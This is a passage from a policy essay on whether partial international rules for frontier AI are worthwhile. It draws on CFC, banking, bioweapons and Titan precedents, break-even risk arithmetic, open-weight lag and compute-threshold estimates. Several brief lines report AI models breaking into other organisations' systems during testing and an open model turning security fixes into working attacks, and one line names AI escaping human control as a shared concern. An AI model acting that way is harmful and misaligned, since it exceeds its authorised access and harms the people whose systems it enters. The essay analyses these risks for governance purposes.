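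A Canadian ship towed Titan from Canada. The country's transport department knew this but did not know that Titan was unregistered, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Other Canadian departments had dealt with OceanGate since 2019, but the transport department had no process for getting their information about the company. International guidelines for passenger submersibles bind operators only in countries that have written them into law.

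Rush was warned repeatedly. In 2018 he fired his director of marine operations, who had raised safety concerns about the first hull. The director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion* reports that the agency did not handle the complaint in time and that the director withdrew it because of the emotional toll of the legal battle. In 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard the hull cracking and warned of a catastrophic failure. A director of engineering refused to approve that year's Titanic dives, and Rush fired him too.

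OceanGate replaced the cracked hull but tested the new one on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers towards the Titanic at 3,840 metres. In 2022 people aboard heard a loud bang, and the hull's sensors gave different readings afterwards. The company was short of money and never analysed the new readings properly. It then left Titan outdoors through much of a Canadian winter without buying a $1,750 cover.

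Rush piloted the last dive himself, so he evidently believed the hull would hold. He was counting on the sensors to warn him in time. The danger to his own life did not make him careful, which is a reason to doubt that AI executives will be careful just because a catastrophe would kill them too.

Nothing changed OceanGate's practices before the deaths. The company then shut down, so the Coast Guard had nobody to penalise. Investigators would have recommended referring Rush for possible prosecution if he had survived. Other submersible companies told them that the 150-foot limit discouraged legal operations and may have encouraged operators like OceanGate to break the rules. OceanGate could have had Titan certified by a classification society without the Coast Guard's passenger licence, so the limit does little to excuse its conduct. The limit's reported effects are still a good reason to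 give developers of unusual AI systems a practical way to get approval.

### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

The four cases differ in how easily outsiders could see what was happening, whether the rule-breakers had an acceptable alternative, what they gained by belonging to the system, and how much harm they could do before anyone noticed.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Substitutes | Benefits of membership | Harm before detection |
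|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | The gas itself, from another country | Other foam chemicals at a somewhat higher price | Trade, and funding for poorer countries | Gradual, over about six years |
| Nauru's banks | Laws and licences, but few of the payments | Other income, though less of it | Access to foreign banks | Billions of dollars, over several years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Very little | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Few | At least 66 deaths, with a risk of many more |
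| Titan | The vessel and its advertising | Proven hulls of steel or titanium | Few, because customers came anyway | Five deaths at once |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but not small ones or most research | Existing and specialised models, for many uses | Strong for most states, weak for the United States and China | Limited so far, but possibly catastrophic |

Large training runs are visible enough to make some kinds of cheating risky. But scientists could measure CFC-11 emissions from outside China, without its permission, and a training run gives off nothing as distinctive. A data centre's heat and electricity use don't reveal what it is training. The Titan submersible was visible too, but officials failed to put together what they knew about it, so a register of data centres would need someone with the authority to follow up.

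Biological weapons are a better comparison for small AI projects, because a few laboratories can do both legal and forbidden work. A frontier project still needs far more equipment than a weapons laboratory did, and a commercial developer eventually has to sell its model. Neither difference would help much if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed and a state then secretly trained a model for its own use.

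Governments may resist inspections for similar reasons. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that China cannot let outsiders access confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. Nuclear inspections are a more hopeful precedent. Finke attributes states' acceptance of them to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments that saw the risks of AI the same way might accept inspections they reject today.

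The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator maker could switch to another chemical and still sell refrigerators. A hospital might manage with an older or specialised AI model, but a developer that wants the most capable model has no substitute. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and still built biological ones, partly because it suspected the United States of doing the same. Even cheap substitutes don't guarantee compliance, since a modest saving was enough to tempt Chinese foam makers to use CFCs.

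Access to AI chips could attract most countries to an agreement, as trade did under the Montreal Protocol. Jurisdictional certification, described earlier, combines this approach with FATF's reviews of national laws. But FATF has been lenient towards the United States, which suggests that members may not apply the rules to a country they depend on. The protocol's threat to restrict trade was also easier to carry out than a ban on American AI services would be, because members would lose little by refusing a holdout's refrigerators.

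This kind of pressure also works slowly. Nauru spent five years on the blacklist, and scientists took about six years to notice the rise in CFC-11 emissions. A frontier developer could train a model in four months and publish its weights long before such pressure had any effect.

The harm from CFC-11 built up slowly enough for China to correct the problem after scientists found it. Titan is closer to the worst fears about AI, because its first complete failure left no chance to correct the problem. But everyone at risk had agreed to the dive, unlike the victims of an AI disaster, though OceanGate misled its customers about the danger.

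Wilkinson and colleagues observe that lasting international rules have more often followed disasters than foresight, citing the nuclear safety agreements after Chernobyl and the banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. They advise governments to prepare treaty texts, technical institutions and monitoring in advance, so that they can act quickly after an AI crisis. This is sensible if the first serious AI disaster leaves governments able to respond. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, because governments agreed to it before anyone could count the victims. But scientists had already reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies expected to be able to sell substitutes.

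## Is regulation that leaves some developers out better than none?

Any frontier AI rules that governments adopt in the next few years will probably leave some developers out. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit, and inspectors would miss many small projects. Partial rules can still be worth having if they reduce the risk from the developers they cover by more than they increase it by helping the others get ahead.

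### The case against partial rules

A treaty restrains the countries that keep their promises, and those may not be the dangerous ones. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They expect that if the United States accepted limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. The most capable AI could then belong to a government that cares less about safety than the one that slowed down.

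They also doubt that competing states would give inspectors the deep access to models, data and private code that checking compliance would probably require. The parties would first have to agree on what makes a model safe, and people disagree about that even within one country.

The Trump administration makes a similar argument about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this argument through the administration's early statements. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

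A country that slows down could lose security and influence as well as sales. McBride and Thierer point out that AI already helps the United States with cyber defence and autonomous military systems. They also worry that China is building data centres and cloud services across the developing world, and would use a stronger position to shape AI as it likes. If a small lead could decide a conflict, a government would be right to hesitate before giving it up.

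But "never" is too strong. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports McBride and Thierer's claim, but China has accepted nuclear inspectors and closed illegal CFC plants. Sacks's complaint is also misleading, because China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023. Abiri cites an account that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

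### The case for partial rules

Rules that leave some developers out can still cover much of the danger at any given time, because few developers work at the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but was well behind the strongest closed American models. American law alone could therefore cover the most dangerous hacking models for several months before developers elsewhere matched them. It could also apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

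Delay is useful even if the others eventually catch up. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company that learned of this danger from a closed model could start delivering its fixes faster before a cheap open model had the same skill.

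Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and being first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are weak.

Abiri argues that Chinese models are catching up with American ones, citing Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which model gives the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, published research, leaks and researchers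 who change jobs.

These figures are old for this field, and users' votes are a poor measure of dangerous skills. Later tests, including CAISI's, have found larger gaps. A short lead also weakens both sides of the argument, because if rivals catch up within months anyway, a careful country gives up little by slowing down but doesn't gain much time either.

A few months could matter far more once AI systems do most AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how better software could then produce still better software without more chips. Rules that were adequate at first could quickly become useless. Abiri accepts that even a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it were decisive. But he expects that countries racing to such systems without safeguards will build something they cannot control.

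### How far can the odds shift?

A simple example shows how much ground careful developers could lose before the rules did more harm than good. Suppose they have a 2% chance of causing a disaster if they are the first to build some dangerous new kind of model. A careless holdout has a 10% chance of causing one if it gets there first, and a 10% chance of getting there first. The figures are invented, and the example ignores everyone who arrives later. The total risk is:

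(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 2.8%

Now suppose that rules cut the careful developers' risk to 1% but slow them down, so the holdout's chance of being first rises to q. The total becomes:

(1 − q) × 1% + q × 10%

The total risk returns to 2.8%, its level without the rules, when the holdout's chance of winning, q, doubles to 20%. If q rises only to 15%, the total is 2.35% and the rules have helped. If q rises to 30%, the total is 3.7% and the world would have been safer without the rules.

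The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous the holdout is.

| Holdout's risk of disaster if first | Total risk without rules | Rules help if the holdout's chance of being first stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1% | 55% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 32.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 11.8% |

Someone who thinks the holdout is only slightly less careful than everyone else should accept even fairly slow rules, but someone who gives it a 50% chance of causing a disaster should worry about a rise of two percentage points. This explains part of the disagreement over China, since people who agree on the value of safety tests may have very different opinions of Chinese developers.

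Some rules could also make the holdout less likely to be first. Stealing a model's weights is one of the quickest ways to catch up, so requiring developers to guard them helps keep the holdout behind. If this requirement cut the holdout's chance of being first from 10% to 8%, and other rules halved the careful developers' risk as before, the total risk would fall to 1.72%. Chip controls could have a similar effect if the holdout could not get enough chips elsewhere.

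### How much time do rules cost?

Whether the holdout's chance doubles depends on how long the rules delay the other developers. In an executive order signed in June 2026, Trump asked federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Thirty days is a quarter of a four-month lead, but a developer would lose less than that because it can keep working on its next model in the meantime.

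Abiri gives examples of oversight that became faster. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. In Britain, a financial regulator's supervised testing scheme cut authorisation time by 40%. Companies that completed their tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, although those companies may have been better to begin with.

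The drug figures are less encouraging for AI than Abiri suggests. A regulator that took 9.9 months over each frontier model could use up a careful developer's whole lead. China's experience is a closer comparison. Baidu waited a long time, but once regulators had standardised the paperwork, they cleared most leading Chinese models within weeks. The first companies to face a new rule may therefore lose the most time.

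Badly designed rules can also be very expensive. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and was hardest on small banks. Limiting frontier rules to a few large companies avoids much of that problem, but those companies must then compete with smaller ones that don't have the same costs.

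### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much time careful developers have. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, slightly more than the three months or so it reported in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

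The lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July is for hacking only. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. This second figure is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer such simulations, and they have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

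AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026. A later comparison, published by Epoch AI in October, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers have less opportunity to train for. It estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. The newsletter Interconnects adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple standard tools instead of the more elaborate ones the models learned to use in training.

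Open-weight developers are also an imperfect stand-in for holdouts, since some of them might join an agreement and a careless developer might keep its best model private. But going by the figures, if participating states merely stopped their own developers at today's level, the best outsiders would probably reach that level in four to eight months. Going further would take them longer, because they would no longer have a more advanced model to learn from.

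### How long would a limit on computing power last?

Participating states could gain more time by keeping holdouts short of chips. But the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as methods improve. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a developer needs only a tenth as much is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

The Scher draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years. With a factor of six, it would take about 1.3 years.

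Nobody knows the rate very precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate for the fall in compute needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. Despite the title, its overall estimate for the next year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A commenter on the full LessWrong post thought this was too high, partly because it relies on benchmark scores.

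| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 200 times | 5 months | 10 months |

A Chinese company can rent up to 758 H100s from one data centre without triggering the November licence rule. A holdout with only those chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If it waited for better methods before starting, it could have an equally capable model in a little over three years at the threefold rate, or a little over two at the sixfold rate. A holdout with more chips would need less time.

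So chip limits might turn a delay of several months into one of two or three years, but only for a developer with few chips of its own. They would delay China as a whole by much less. The estimates also assume that the holdout learns of the better methods. Participating states could slow this by keeping research secret, which would be easier inside a few companies than across a whole field. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, so companies might have to guard their data as closely as their algorithms.

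A model also becomes harder to control once people can run it at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A rule that covers data centres can delay this, but it has little effect on people who already have the model.

### Can one holdout cause the harm alone?

Suppose an open-weight model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Once one holdout published it, nine careful developers could not take it back. If the holdout is certain to publish, rules for the others can at best delay the harm. Governments would have to use that time to prepare, which they can do without the holdout's consent. For example, they could require companies that make DNA to order to check what customers order.

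Regulating only some developers can still help when a holdout might publish by mistake. In the earlier example of 10 developers, each with a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 40%. If rules reliably stopped eight of them, the chance would fall to about 10%, though a mistake by either of the other two could still cause the whole disaster.

Other harms, such as fraud, manipulation and break-ins by badly supervised agents, grow with the number of developers and how widely people use their models. Suppose 10 developers each cause 20 break-ins a year, or 200 in total (also an invented figure). Rules that halve the number at eight of them would reduce the total to 120, even if the other two change nothing. The total would return to 200 only if those two tripled their break-ins, perhaps by taking the others' customers.

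Partial rules are therefore much easier to justify when harms are cumulative. McBride and Thierer's argument about rivals is most convincing when whoever comes first can do something irreversible or gain a decisive advantage. It is a weak reason to let a company test hacking agents without a secure sandbox, because having a careless rival abroad doesn't protect the people whose systems those agents break into.

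Hacking with open-weight models falls somewhere in between. One published model gives every criminal the same tool, but the damage depends on how many of them use it and how many systems are still vulnerable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary testing scheme did not then cover open-source models. This is a serious gap, but tests of closed models still give warning of what open ones may soon be able to do.

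Time to prepare is useful only if someone uses it. A software company can sometimes fix a vulnerability in days, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, so a six-month delay could protect the software company and do little for the hospital.

### Will agreement come only after a crisis?

Partial rules might also affect whether a fuller agreement follows. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They don't claim that a crisis would produce good rules, or any at all. The opportunity also closes quickly, as public attention moves on and companies and governments go back to defending their interests.

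They attribute the strong response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to the fact that it hit all the major economies at once. Experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the world about $8 billion. It led to stronger national cyber authorities and clearer expectations of how states should behave, but nothing comparable to the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

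An AI crisis might not affect countries equally. If an American company's agents shut down hospitals in China, the two countries would suffer very different losses, and their governments might spend the first weeks arguing about blame. An accident that hurt both would give them a better reason to cooperate. Governments can't choose which kind of crisis they get, so a plan that relies on one to bring them together is risky, in addition to the harm the crisis would do to its victims.

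Partial regulation would leave governments better prepared, because a state that already licenses developers would have inspectors, incident records and people who know how to test a model. Few states have much of this now. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

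A weak rule can also make a stronger one less likely. Politicians may point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and the companies it covers may resist replacing a rule they have already adapted to. Governments could reduce this danger by including a review date in the rule, or by having stricter duties take effect automatically after an event such as a serious loss of control over an AI system.

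GCSP's article, an opinion piece first published by Forbes, is more hopeful that agreement can come before a crisis. It says governments already share four concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and AI that escapes human control. It suggests building on these with shared tests, incident reports and a compute threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would need regular review because, at the threefold rate, a developer could use less than 10^26 FLOP in a little over two years to match a model that takes 10^27 now.

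Agreeing on a list of dangers is much easier than accepting limits, and several of the measures that GCSP counts as progress are voluntary. The Hugging Face breach was too small to test Wilkinson's argument properly. In the following months, the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, but neither accepted a limit on training. Six American companies also signed a voluntary accord.
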